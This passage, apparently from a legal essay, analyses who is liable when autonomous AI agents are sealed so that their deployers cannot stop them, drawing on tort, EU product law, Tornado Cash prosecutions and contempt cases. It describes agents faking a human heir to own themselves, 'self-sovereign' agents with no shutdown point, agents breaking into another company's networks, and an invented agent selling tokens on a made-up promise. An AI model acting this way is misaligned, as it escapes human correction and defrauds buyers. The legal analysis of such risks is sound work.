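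They admit that no existing proposal meets all four. Votes by token holders favour the rich, and a blockchain rule's permanence makes it hard to evade but also hard to repeal if it is bad.

Hu and Rong's proposal also weakens the claim that governing by directing rules at people has failed. Somebody would have to persuade or compel chip makers and blockchain developers to adopt the proposed rules, and Hu and Rong say these people can still be reached. The authorities would lose the deployer as a point of control but keep several others.

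*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes using registration to exclude agents without owners. Nobody could register an agent that acts on its own behalf. An agent cut off from the person it worked for would lose its authority when its credential expired or it went too long without checking in, and participating services would then refuse to deal with it.

Hu and Fangting describe how an agent might cheat such a system. In their fictional future, every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. One agent buys proof-of-personhood credentials on the grey market, pays people to pass the biometric checks, and registers a human heir who does not exist. When its real owner dies, ownership passes to the fake heir, so the agent in effect owns itself while its paperwork remains in order. People already use front men and shell companies to hide who controls a business, and an A-corp's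 public list of owners would be open to the same trick.

### Tolerating agents that nobody owns

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks that agents without owners will exist regardless of the law. In an essay on his site, Hyperdimensional, he says he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release such agents.

Ball distinguishes "self-sovereign" agents from rogue ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's approval. They were rogue, but their model still ran on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have shut it down. A self-sovereign agent pays its own bills and has no single point at which it can be shut down, but it may obey the law.

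Ball opposes a complete ban because an agent that could not earn money legally would still have to pay for computing power, so a ban would push it towards crime. He compares this to how the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. Under his alternative, every agent would have a permanent identifier, linked to a human if it worked for one. The authorities could blacklist self-sovereign agents that committed crimes and freeze their assets, while lawful ones could trade. Even lawful agents might face limits on buying houses or operating bulldozers. People could still post on social media anonymously, but probably not rent large amounts of computing power that way.

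The incentive is plausible, but it works only if blacklisting harms the agent. Freezing the agent's stablecoins would do that, but its ether would be much harder to freeze, and the agent could spend it with anyone willing to ignore the list. Ball admits that nobody is close to building the identification system, and he expects the effort to fail if the American government leads it.

He is also too certain, given that nearly all of Spore.fun's sealed agents soon failed. But much more capable models are now available, and agents built on them may be better at earning enough to keep running.

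Ball disagrees with Arbel and colleagues about whether a lawful agent needs an owner. Neither proposal would help someone cheated by a sealed agent before its system existed. That person would have to rely on the remedies courts already have.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. Nora Lind, a software developer with a known name and address, launches a sealed agent called Pelican. It sells a token on social media and tells buyers that a licensed fund will buy the token back at full price whenever they ask. No such fund exists, but buyers pay $500,000 before anyone checks.

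Pelican now holds $300,000 in a stablecoin, which the issuer can freeze, and $200,000 in ether, which has no issuer. All the buyers' money is still in its wallet, apart from a negligible amount spent on rent. Pelican runs on a single server and pays the hosting company itself, so it is a Level 2 agent. The enclave created the wallet's key and keeps it only in working memory. Lind cannot log in, spend the money, install a new version or switch off the server.

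Nobody yet knows where the story about the fund came from. Lind may have written it into Pelican's instructions, or the language model may have made it up after she could no longer correct it.

The buyers might want:

- $500,000 in damages from Lind;
- a fine or prison sentence for Lind, if they can persuade a prosecutor to take the case;
- an order telling Lind to stop the sale, correct the false statements and return the money;
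- an order telling the hosting company to switch off the server, or to preserve it for an expert to examine;
- the removal of Pelican's posts and the suspension of its account;
- a freeze on the stablecoin, followed by payment of the $300,000 to them;
- seizure of the ether.

Some of these requests conflict. Switching off the server would end the sale but also destroy the only key to $200,000 in ether.

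## Damages and punishment for the people who launch a locked agent

Pelican's buyers want $500,000 from Nora Lind, and some want her imprisoned. A court could order either whether or not she controls Pelican today. The buyers or a prosecutor would have to show that she did something wrong when she launched it, or that the law makes her pay even if she did nothing wrong.

No court appears to have decided this question for a sealed AI agent. The closest cases concern blockchain programs that nobody could change and organisations that claimed to have nobody in charge. But the buyers' lawyers would probably start with ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs.

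### Was the launch careless?

To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. Courts judge the defendant's care at the time of the conduct, so a deployer may have been careless in launching an agent even if they can no longer control it.

Lind would clearly have been careless to tell Pelican to raise as much money as it could by any means, or to launch it without testing what it would promise to buyers. It is harder to say whether giving up the ability to correct Pelican is itself a breach.

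In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Leaving it out is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose Lind could have let three independent people pause Pelican's sales, at a cost of $4,000. If leaving out the pause created a 3 percent chance of losing $500,000, the expected loss was $15,000, and she should have built it. If the chance was 0.5 percent, the expected loss was only $2,500. Courts rarely have such figures, but they do have to weigh the same things.

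Lind could reply that locking herself out protected buyers from theft. This is a serious answer, and it justifies giving up the power to spend the agent's money or rewrite its program. But it does little to justify giving up the power to stop the agent, since a pause that can't move any money leaves buyers just as safe from theft.

A few agents might need protection even from a pause. If an agent publishes documents that a government wants to suppress, its users may worry that someone will force the deployer to switch it off. That worry doesn't justify protecting a token seller from a pause.

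Even if leaving out the pause was careless, it may not have caused the loss. aiPool took in more than 10,000 SOL in under two hours. If Pelican's buyers paid that quickly while everyone who could have used a pause was asleep, it would not have prevented the loss, and the buyers would need to identify another mistake, such as the lack of any limit on what Pelican could promise. If the money arrived over several weeks, the missing pause is much more likely to have caused some of the loss.

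Foreseeability is less of an obstacle. A claimant usually has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and language models are well known to make things up. Anyone who uses one to sell tokens can foresee that it may make false claims to promote them.

The deployer's liability is less clear if a stranger manipulated the agent or the supplier changed the model. A third party's deliberate wrongdoing can break the chain of causation, but this is less likely when the missing precaution should have guarded against that wrongdoing. Strangers taught Spore.fun's agent to behave as though it owned "Betty's token", so later deployers would struggle to argue that such manipulation was unforeseeable. If the supplier replaced the model, Lind could argue that a different system caused the harm. The buyers would answer that she chose a model that someone else could replace, then gave up her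 ability to respond.

The buyers' biggest problem may be that they lost only money. Courts in England and the United States are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury or property damage. They make exceptions, such as for claims against some people who give advice knowing that others will rely on it. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), nineteen people sued after losing cryptocurrency. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let part of their negligence claim go ahead against alleged partners in a DAO, a group that usually makes decisions by token vote. The judge said it appeared to be the first case of its kind. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the decision does not establish that anyone was careless.

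A deployer can also be careless after the launch. Lind doesn't need Pelican's passwords to announce on her own social media account that the fund does not exist. The law does not generally require people to rescue strangers, but it often requires more of someone who created the danger. If buyers had already paid $100,000 when she discovered the lie, and she said nothing, those who paid the other $400,000 afterwards would have a stronger claim than the earlier buyers.

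### Dangerous activities and escaped animals

Under strict liability, a person has to pay for harm even if they took every reasonable care. The standard American example is blasting rock with explosives. The rule is meant for uncommon activities that remain very dangerous however careful everyone is, and it generally covers only physical harm. It fits Pelican badly because Pelican's buyers lost money, and a pause or a limit on its promises might have made it much safer.

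The rules on animals are a closer match, because an animal also acts without instructions and can escape its keeper. The French Civil Code makes an animal's owner, or whoever is using it, liable for the damage it causes, even if it has strayed or escaped. England's Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous species strictly liable. A keeper who stops owning or possessing the animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one, so a person who releases the animal is still liable.

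If the same rule applied to agents, a lock-out would not reduce the deployer's liability. Lind would remain Pelican's keeper until somebody else took over. A legislature could adopt such a rule, but a court would have trouble deriving it from existing law.

The English Act divides animals by species, and the keeper of a tiger knows roughly how tigers behave. Two agents that run on the same model may behave very differently, depending on their instructions and tools. One may tell jokes while the other sells fraudulent tokens. An agent can also persuade people to hand over their savings, which a tiger cannot do. The law of fraud and misrepresentation already covers false statements, and courts applying it consider what the speaker knew.

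It is also unclear who would count as an agent's next keeper. Somebody who takes in a stray dog can tie it up or train it, but a company hosting a sealed agent can't see what the agent is doing or train it, though it can switch it off. If the host became the keeper simply by renting out a server, the deployer could shift liability to a company that may not have known what it was running.

### The European Union's new product rules

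The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) offers a newer form of strict liability. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It does not cover TEE_HEE, Freysa, aiPool or the first Spore.fun agents, which all launched before then.

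A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The Directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) adds that developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers. Free, open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes an agent's code would probably be exempt, but Lind, whose agent sells tokens, probably would not. She might argue that she never marketed Pelican, because buyers received tokens and not the agent. But the rules can also cover a product that is never sold, once somebody first uses it commercially in the EU.

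A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, as European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. The timing of the defect then decides how much the lock-out matters:

1. If the defect existed when the product reached the market, the manufacturer is liable, and its loss of control afterwards makes no difference.
2. If the defect probably arose later, the manufacturer has a defence.
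3. The manufacturer loses that defence if the later defect came from software, a connected service or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control.

"Manufacturer's control" here covers changes and connections that the manufacturer makes, authorises or consents to. It also covers the mere ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, mentioned only what the manufacturer authorised. The broader wording makes it hard for an ordinary software company to avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose later, because the company can nearly always send out a fix.

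A deployer locked out of its own agent cannot correct it. For example, a sealed agent might give advice about medicines, and two years after its launch the supplier might replace the underlying model with one that recommends a dangerous dose. A company that could have corrected the agent would lose the later-defect defence. A deployer that gave up the ability to correct it seems to be better off, which is a strange result for a law meant to encourage safety updates.

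A claimant has two good answers to the later-defect defence. First, the deployer arguably consented to the changes by connecting the agent to a model that its supplier was free to change, and consent counts as control. Second, the agent already lacked any means of repair on launch day. If people are entitled to expect that somebody can correct software that gives medical advice, the lock-out itself made the agent defective from the start, and the defence does not arise.

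The second argument seems stronger for agents that can injure people, though no court has yet considered it. The Directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, but another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of most connected products to fix security flaws, mainly from December 2027. Breaking a safety rule counts towards a finding of defect. A deployer could argue that users chose the agent because nobody could alter it, but that defence would be weak against a patient who knew nothing about enclaves and would fail against a bystander, who never chose the agent.

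Liability may shift if somebody later gains the power to change the agent. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control is responsible for the modified version, unless the harm came from a part that the change did not affect. A group that approves a new version of an agent could therefore be liable as if it were the manufacturer.

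Sealing the agent can also leave claimants without evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, and if the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. But a deployer who cannot open the enclave may have no logs to disclose. The court must still presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

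Under the Directive, a third party's act, such as manipulating the agent, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the harm. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or twenty-five years for some injuries that take a long time to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period, but a truly locked agent may never undergo one.

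None of this helps Pelican's buyers, because the Directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as $500,000 spent because of a false promise. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. Anyone whose reputation an agent damaged would also need to rely on another law.

### Alexey Pertsev and the unstoppable contracts

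Criminal courts have already dealt with a kind of lock-out in the case of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency program. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool and receives a secret note. Whoever has the note can withdraw the same amount to a different address, and nothing on the public ledger connects the withdrawal to the deposit. In May 2020 the developers gave up all control over the pools' smart contracts by setting the operator address to zero. They could still work on the website and other software around the pools, but nobody could alter the pools or take them offline.

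Dutch prosecutors charged Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, with habitual money laundering involving 535,809 ether, worth about $1.2 billion, from 36 hacks. On May 14, 2024, the Court of East Brabant (2024) convicted him. It sentenced him to five years and four months in prison and refused to return his seized Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency, according to the court's English summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*.

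Pertsev's lawyers argued that he no longer had any influence over the contracts. Moneyness' *I didn't launder the cash, your honor. The robot did* (2024) captures this defence in its title. The judges rejected the defence because the contracts had become unstoppable through "conscious choices by the designers". They reasoned that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do it. It also did not matter that users kept control of their deposits, since under Dutch law a person can conceal the origin of money without possessing it.

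The prosecution also had to prove intent. Dutch law accepts conditional intent, in which a person knowingly accepts a significant chance of the result. The judges noted that authorities had been warning about similar services since 2014. Nearly 30 percent of the ether deposited in Tornado Cash came from hacks, and Pertsev had taken part in chats about the thefts. He kept improving the software until his arrest in August 2022. When victims asked for help, the team had a standard reply saying it could do nothing for them.

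The founders had handed formal control to a DAO in December 2020, but this did not help Pertsev either. Like him, the token holders could not change the pools. He, his co-founders and a couple of investors had received 30 percent of the voting tokens, and the team sometimes made changes without asking the other holders.

The ruling on self-inflicted helplessness applies naturally to an enclave, though the judges were not considering AI. A deployer who seals an agent and then says "I can't stop it" makes much the same argument as Pertsev did. But the judges also relied on the fact that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had intended. If Pelican made up the story about the fund, it did something Lind had not designed it to do, and that part of the reasoning would not apply.

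Intent would also be harder to prove than it was against Pertsev. Much of the evidence against him came from the two years after he gave up control of the pools, when he was still working on the project. If a deployer launches an agent and never touches it again, a prosecutor would have only the launch as evidence of intent. The Dutch law firm Hertoghs Advocaten argues in *Tornado Cash* that even in Pertsev's case, the judges did not explain what he knew when he set up the system, or what he could have done at the time of each transaction if the system was unstoppable.

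Pertsev has appealed, and he left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his case. In 2026 the hearing still had no date, and a panel moderator hoped it would take place in 2027, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026). His appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether somebody who cannot change a program should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with it. She compares him to a car manufacturer whose product becomes a getaway car. The worry about endless liability is fair. The comparison is less convincing, because the judges found that concealment was Tornado Cash's core activity, and escaping from the police is not the main use of cars.

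Hu and Rong argue that punishment fails against such systems as deterrence, retribution, incapacitation and rehabilitation. But retribution was possible in Pertsev's case, because the prosecutors knew whom they blamed. Complaints about the case also provide some evidence of deterrence. On the same panel as de Boer, André Omietanski, the general counsel of the software company Aztec Labs, warned that legal uncertainty would make developers set up outside the Netherlands and the EU. Omietanski is an interested party, and a developer who moves abroad may still launch the program there, but developers who worry about prosecution can be deterred.

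### Roman Storm and two meanings of control

American prosecutors charged Pertsev's co-founder Roman Storm with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Storm's lawyers asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the case, arguing in part that Tornado Cash never controlled its users' money.

Storm's argument was about who could spend the deposits, while Pertsev's main defence was that he could not change the software. A deployer whose agent holds the only key to its wallet could make both arguments.

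Prosecutors replied that a business can transfer something without controlling it, just as a frying pan transfers heat. The Blockchain Association, a trade group, compared Tornado Cash to someone who drives a hungry friend to a restaurant rather than delivering the food. Failla agreed with the prosecutors in 2024. "A control requirement is not in the statute," she said, according to a lawyer quoted in L33tz's *Tornado Cash*. On the laundering charge, she ruled that Storm had to know he was dealing with the proceeds of some crime, but did not have to know which crime.

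Failla explained her decision on a conference call and did not plan to publish a written opinion, so her reasoning may not bind anyone outside the case, as Coin Center points out in *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss*. The advocacy group also disputes the result. It distinguishes two forms of the money transmitting offence. The first is failing to register with the financial authorities, and Coin Center argued that the rules on who had to register were too unclear to support a prosecution. The second is knowingly transmitting criminal money, which requires proof of what the defendant knew. Prosecutors dropped the registration theory before the trial, as Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* discusses.

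After a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm on August 6, 2025, of the money transmitting conspiracy, which carries at most five years in prison. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) reports that the jury could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges, so he was neither convicted nor acquitted of them. Storm had not yet been sentenced when the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the verdict in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*. Prosecutors said that he and his co-founders had made more than $12 million from the business.

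Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) infers that the jury was not persuaded by Storm's argument that he lacked control over who used the platform. That may be right, but juries do not give reasons, and the jurors may simply have believed that Storm knew where the money came from and kept operating a profitable service. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would treat a deployer who earns nothing from an agent and learns of its crimes only afterwards.

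### When token holders are in charge

Some deployers give an agent's token holders power over it, and courts have begun to decide who can be sued in such cases. The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives trading, sued Ooki DAO, a decentralized autonomous organization whose trading platform had previously belonged to a company. In December 2022 a federal court in California treated the DAO as an unincorporated association that the regulator could sue. No one appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

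That was a default judgment, so no defendant had contested the regulator's case. It was against the DAO itself and did not order any individual token holder to pay. The same group, under its previous name, bZx DAO, was the organisation in the negligence case described earlier, where the claimants did sue individual members.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a case against a group whose founders seemed out of reach. One lived in Cyprus, another on a remote Australian territory, and nobody appeared to know where the third was. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 of Lido's tokens and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO and four investment firms that had bought tokens from it, accusing them of selling unregistered securities.

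A company called Dolphin argued that Lido was only autonomous software, so nobody could sue it. The judge rejected this argument for the purposes of an early motion. Lido allegedly had a treasury and more than 70 employees, and token holders voted on its decisions. The judge described these as "the actions of an entity run by people". Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they do not intend to. The judge let the claims against three investors proceed because Samuels had described how they took part in running Lido or planned to. He dismissed the claims against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had said too little about its role.

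Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* discusses the two cases together. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that people who buy tokens later could face unlimited liability for what the DAO has already done if they become partners. It also notes that this was an early ruling and that Samuels could still lose.

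In the Lido decision, the judge rejected the "it's just software" defence because there seemed to be plenty of people behind the software. That does not mean courts will never accept the defence. The judge did not have to decide whether it could succeed without such people, and a sealed agent with no employees, votes or owners' meetings would raise that question.

The partnership theory is more useful against an agent whose program a group can change. Suppose five people approve each new version of a trading agent and share its fees. If a court treats them as partners and the agent causes $500,000 of harm, a victim may be able to collect the full amount from any of them who has the money. Three unpaid volunteers who can only pause the agent look much less like partners, because they do not share in a business for profit. Courts should keep that distinction clear, because sensible people will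 not volunteer for that role if it could make them liable as partners.

### Deployers who are missing, broke or long gone

Damages are of little use without a defendant. Samuels could sue Lido's rich investors, but an agent launched by one anonymous person may have nobody else behind it. A statute that named an owner by default would provide a legal defendant, though not necessarily one who could pay.

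An agent can also cause more harm than its deployer could repay. If Lind has $90,000 in savings and no other assets, a judgment for $500,000 would bring the buyers at most 18 cents for every dollar they lost. She would also have had less reason to be careful, since she could lose no more than $90,000 of her own money however much harm the agent did. The threat of prison might still deter her, which is one reason criminal law matters more when deployers are poor.

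A deployer may be sued many years after launching an agent because, outside the EU's product rules, the period for bringing a claim often starts when the harm happens or the victim discovers it. But causation becomes harder to prove over time. An agent that has run for eight years may have used several models and stored millions of messages from strangers, so its deployer's original instructions could be a minor cause of what it does, or no cause at all.

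### What Lind would owe

The buyers' case against Lind depends most on where the story about the fund came from. If she wrote it into Pelican's instructions knowing it was false, this is ordinary fraud, and she could owe the full $500,000 and go to prison. Locking herself out would not help her and might make her look worse, because it made sure nobody could correct the lie.

The attestation certificate could help prove this, because it records what Lind launched. If the certificate's measurements cover the instructions, a court could order her to produce them and then check them against the recorded hash, which a more innocent version written afterwards would not match.

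If the language model invented the fund, the buyers would need another basis for their claim. They could argue that Lind was careless in letting Pelican sell tokens with no limits on its promises, but they would still face the restrictions on claims for purely financial loss. Their case would be stronger if a court treated Pelican's statements as hers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for itself. Unlike Lind, though, the airline could have corrected its chatbot at any time.

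American securities law might be simpler. Buyers of an unregistered security can claim their money back, with interest, from the person who sold it, without proving carelessness or fraud. Pelican's token would have to count as a security, which depends on how it was sold, and Lind would have to count as a seller. Promoting a token can be enough to make someone a seller, as the judge accepted in Lido's case. The buyers would have a good argument if she advertised it from her own account. If only Pelican did, they would again have to persuade a court that its posts were hers.

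A prosecutor would find fraud harder to prove if the model invented the story, because carelessness is not usually enough. A conviction would be more likely with evidence that Lind had seen Pelican generate similar falsehoods in testing and launched it anyway, or that she kept promoting the token after she learned the truth.

The buyers cannot recover the same loss twice. If they got back the $300,000 that Pelican holds in a stablecoin, Lind would owe at most $200,000, apart from interest and costs. Her $90,000 in savings would still leave them $110,000 short. Pelican could also go on selling tokens using the same story, and every new buyer could have a claim against the same savings.

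## Court orders that the deployer can no longer obey

Pelican's $200,000 in ether would more than cover the $110,000 that its buyers might still be missing. But Lind could not obey an order to hand over the ether or to stop Pelican from selling tokens. A lock-out threatens such orders more directly than any other kind of remedy. Courts have long dealt with people who say they cannot obey, including some who deliberately made themselves unable to. The best-known cases are American.

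### Contempt and the defence of impossibility

A person who disobeys a court order may be in contempt of court. In civil contempt, the judge pressures the person to obey by fining or jailing them until they do. This works only if the person can end the punishment by obeying, that is, if they "hold the keys to the jail cell" (North Dakota Senate Judiciary Committee, record on child support, 1999). Criminal contempt punishes past defiance, and obeying later does not cancel the sentence.

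The Department of Justice's *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, an archived guide for prosecutors, calls good-faith inability to comply with a court order a complete defence to criminal contempt. Inability also matters in civil contempt, because jail can't make people do what they are unable to do.

In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court explained who has to show what when someone claims to be unable to obey a court order. In 1979 the American tax authority demanded the records of two companies from their president, Rylander. He dodged court papers for months, and did not appeal when a judge ordered him to produce the records. At his contempt hearing he swore that he neither had the records nor had given them to anyone else, then refused to answer questions about this, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

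The Supreme Court accepted that a person may defend against a civil contempt charge by showing that they cannot comply now. If compliance is impossible, there is no reason to continue the case. But the person has to produce evidence, and Rylander's sworn statement did not count because nobody could question him about it. His right to silence meant he did not have to answer questions, but he still needed evidence that he could not comply.

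Rylander was also too late to argue that he had lacked the records when the judge made the order, because he had not said so beforehand. A deployer should therefore explain the lock-out as soon as a claimant asks for an order. If she waits until the contempt hearing, the judge may presume that she still has whatever control the order assumed.

The side bringing the case must prove more in criminal contempt than in civil contempt. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, filed in the child support case *Hicks v. Feiock*, the Department of Justice argued that states could make people prove their inability to comply in civil contempt, and distinguished this from a criminal prosecution. The Supreme Court accepted the distinction in 1988. According to a later department brief, the trial judge also convicted Rylander of criminal contempt and sentenced him to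 six months, though an appeals court held that he had not properly waived his right to a lawyer.

### Two offshore trusts

The closest precedents to a lock-out involve people who put money beyond their own reach. A trustee holds property for somebody else's benefit, and an offshore asset protection trust uses a trustee in a country whose courts typically ignore American orders. The trust often has a duress clause, which removes the powers of the settlor (the person who created the trust) when a court tries to reach the money.

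The Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999) involved Denyse and Michael Anderson, whose telemarketing company sold $5,000 stakes in late-night commercials and promised a 50 percent return within 60 to 90 days. The venture was a Ponzi scheme. The Andersons' company raised at least $13 million and kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions. The couple put their profits into a Cook Islands trust that they had created in 1995, nearly two years before they joined the scheme.

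The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, sued in 1998, and a judge ordered the Andersons to bring the money back. They faxed their co-trustee, a company called AsiaCiti, asking it to return the funds. AsiaCiti replied that the court's order was an event of duress, removed them as trustees and kept the money.

The trial judge did not believe that the Andersons were helpless, and jailed them for contempt. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding. The couple had already got more than $1 million out of the trust to pay their taxes. They were also its "protectors", with the power to certify that no duress had occurred. When the FTC told the judge about this role, they immediately tried to resign, which suggested that they knew how much power it gave them.

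Because a settlor can send a request knowing that the trustee will refuse it, the Ninth Circuit said the burden of proving impossibility in such cases would be "especially high". It also doubted that people could rely on an inability they had deliberately created, but it did not decide that question.

Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, answered the same question three years later in *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002). Lawrence had put about $7 million into an offshore trust two months before an arbitration award of $20.4 million against him. Later amendments to the trust added a duress clause and barred him from ever benefiting from it. After he filed for bankruptcy, a judge ordered him to turn over the trust's assets. When he did not, the judge ordered him jailed and fined him $10,000 a day. Lawrence tried to appoint the official handling his bankruptcy as the new trustee, but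 the existing trustees did not respond, and he said he could do nothing more.

The Eleventh Circuit found that he still had control in practice, because he could appoint trustees who could make him a beneficiary again. Someone who claims to be unable to comply must also have made "all reasonable efforts" in good faith, and an appointment he knew the trustees would ignore did not qualify. The judges added that a real inability would not have excused him, because he had created it himself. It did not matter that he had done so before the bankruptcy case began, since he had expected to lose the arbitration.

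That last part was a fallback, because the judges had already decided that Lawrence could comply. It is hard to know how firmly they would apply it to someone who had proved a complete loss of control. Arline Grant, another settlor of an offshore trust, later convinced a court that she had no control over the assets, and avoided jail.

Jail did not make the Andersons or Lawrence hand over the money. The Andersons left custody in December 1998, still in contempt. Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*, a page by a firm that advises on asset protection, reports that the trustee turned over $1.2 million in 2002, but only at the end of a separate lawsuit in the Cook Islands. Lawrence spent about six and a quarter years in prison, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, until a court decided in 2006 that prison no longer put any pressure on him.

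### How far the comparison holds

Like the settlors, a deployer who seals an agent gives up a power and may later tell a judge that the power is gone. The judge would start by looking for powers the deployer still has. Just as Lawrence could choose new trustees, a deployer may be able to choose the people who approve new versions of the agent. The judge could also check whether the deployer had taken money out, as the Andersons had for their taxes. A public ledger would show whether the agent's wallet had ever sent money to an address the deployer uses.

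The comparison is weaker if the deployer really has lost control. AsiaCiti was run by people, who could have changed their minds when they heard that their clients were in jail, whereas an enclave runs the same program however long its deployer is jailed. Jail may still work on a deployer who is lying about having no access, so the judge needs good evidence about whether access remains.

A deployer may have better evidence than the settlors, who could offer little besides the trust documents and their own word. Lind could produce Pelican's source code, the attestation certificate matching it, and an expert to explain that the program created the wallet's key and contains no instruction to release it. This evidence comes close to meeting the Ninth Circuit's requirement that people show "categorically and in detail" why they can't comply.

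A certificate could help even if Lind stays silent for fear of a fraud charge, because an expert can answer questions about it. Rylander's evidence failed because it consisted of his own statement, which he would not let anyone test.

The certificate does not show whether the people who approve new versions are Lind's friends, or whether she secretly owns the hosting company. It may be months old by the time of the hearing. To prove that the certificate is recent, the buyers could ask for a new one containing a number that the judge has just chosen. But the program inside the enclave has to request the certificate and insert the number, and if the sealed program was written without that function, it cannot be added later. If Lind ever had physical access to a suitable chip, the expert would also have to consider forgery.

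If the judge is convinced, the Eleventh Circuit's two rules point to different outcomes. Lind is in contempt, because she caused her own inability to comply and so cannot use it as a defence. But civil imprisonment must end once there is no realistic prospect that it will produce compliance, and in her case there was never any prospect. The sensible result is not to jail her for civil contempt at all. A judge might still make her compensate the buyers for losses her disobedience caused, since Lind can pay them without opening Pelican's wallet.

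If the judge is unsure whether someone can comply, the time that person spends in jail becomes crude evidence. Lawrence refused to give up about $7 million, which in effect meant staying in prison for roughly $1.1 million a year. Few people would do the same for $200,000, so if Lind still had not produced the ether after several months, it would be increasingly likely that she couldn't. But this would mean jailing someone who may be unable to comply just to find out whether she can, and a good technical examination would be quicker and much less cruel.

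### When the deployer gave up control

The same lock-out looks very different depending on when and why it happened. Lind is in the best position if she sealed Pelican before anyone had a claim, to convince buyers that she couldn't steal their money. She could then say that her inability to obey a court was a side effect.

Acting early is not enough unless the purpose was also innocent. The Andersons created their trust before they sold any stakes in the commercials, but they admitted that it was part of an asset protection plan, so the Ninth Circuit could describe their inability to comply as the intended result. A judge would probably look for similar evidence in what a deployer wrote at the launch. aiPool's founder publicly asked whether agents could issue tokens where the law stopped humans from doing so, which would be hard to present as innocent in court.

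Suppose Lind kept a key that could install new versions of Pelican, and destroyed it the day after the buyers' lawyer wrote to her. She would not have disobeyed an order, because there wasn't one yet, but she would be in much the same position as Lawrence, who acted when he expected to lose. The rule against relying on a self-created inability makes the most sense in a case like this.

If she destroyed the key after a judge had ordered her to use it, she would be defying the order, and criminal contempt would fit well. The good-faith defence would fail because she could have obeyed when the order arrived. Civil contempt would still not bring back the key. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in Rylander's case, wrote that under the traditional rule nobody could be in civil contempt for failing to do something they could not currently do, even if they had once been able to do it and had wrongfully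 refused. That seems a better approach than the Eleventh Circuit's, because it lets a court punish her for destroying the key without acting as if more time in jail could restore it.

Software makes a fourth case possible, in which the lock-out happens automatically. Lind could write a program that cancels her powers after thirty days, or as soon as it finds news of a lawsuit against her. The second version is a duress clause written in code. The Eleventh Circuit agreed that Lawrence's duress clause was void against his creditors under Florida law. A judge could declare Lind's code void too, but the program would still cancel her powers.

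With the thirty-day version, a claim on the tenth day would leave the deployer twenty days to act. If she knew about the claim and let the time run out, a court could fairly treat her as if she had thrown away the key herself. The date she gave up control is often easy to prove. If a blockchain contract controls who can approve new versions, the ledger records when she gave up that power.

### Building in a way to obey

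Perez proposes a legal duty to keep an agent stoppable at every point where someone could halt it. Little current law requires this. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, but a program that sells tokens may not count as high-risk. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified what had to be preserved during a stop or when the system could start again.

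A deployer could still build in such a power voluntarily. The simplest form is a timed release like TEE_HEE's, which was due to return the makers' account to them after seven days. A timed release suits a social media account better than a wallet. If Lind regained control of Pelican after a month, she could obey an order to return the money, but she could also take it for herself, and Pelican might already have spent it.

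Another option is to let a quorum of key holders, such as three out of five, pause sales or refund buyers but do nothing else. Unlike a group that approves new versions of the agent, they could not steal from the wallet.

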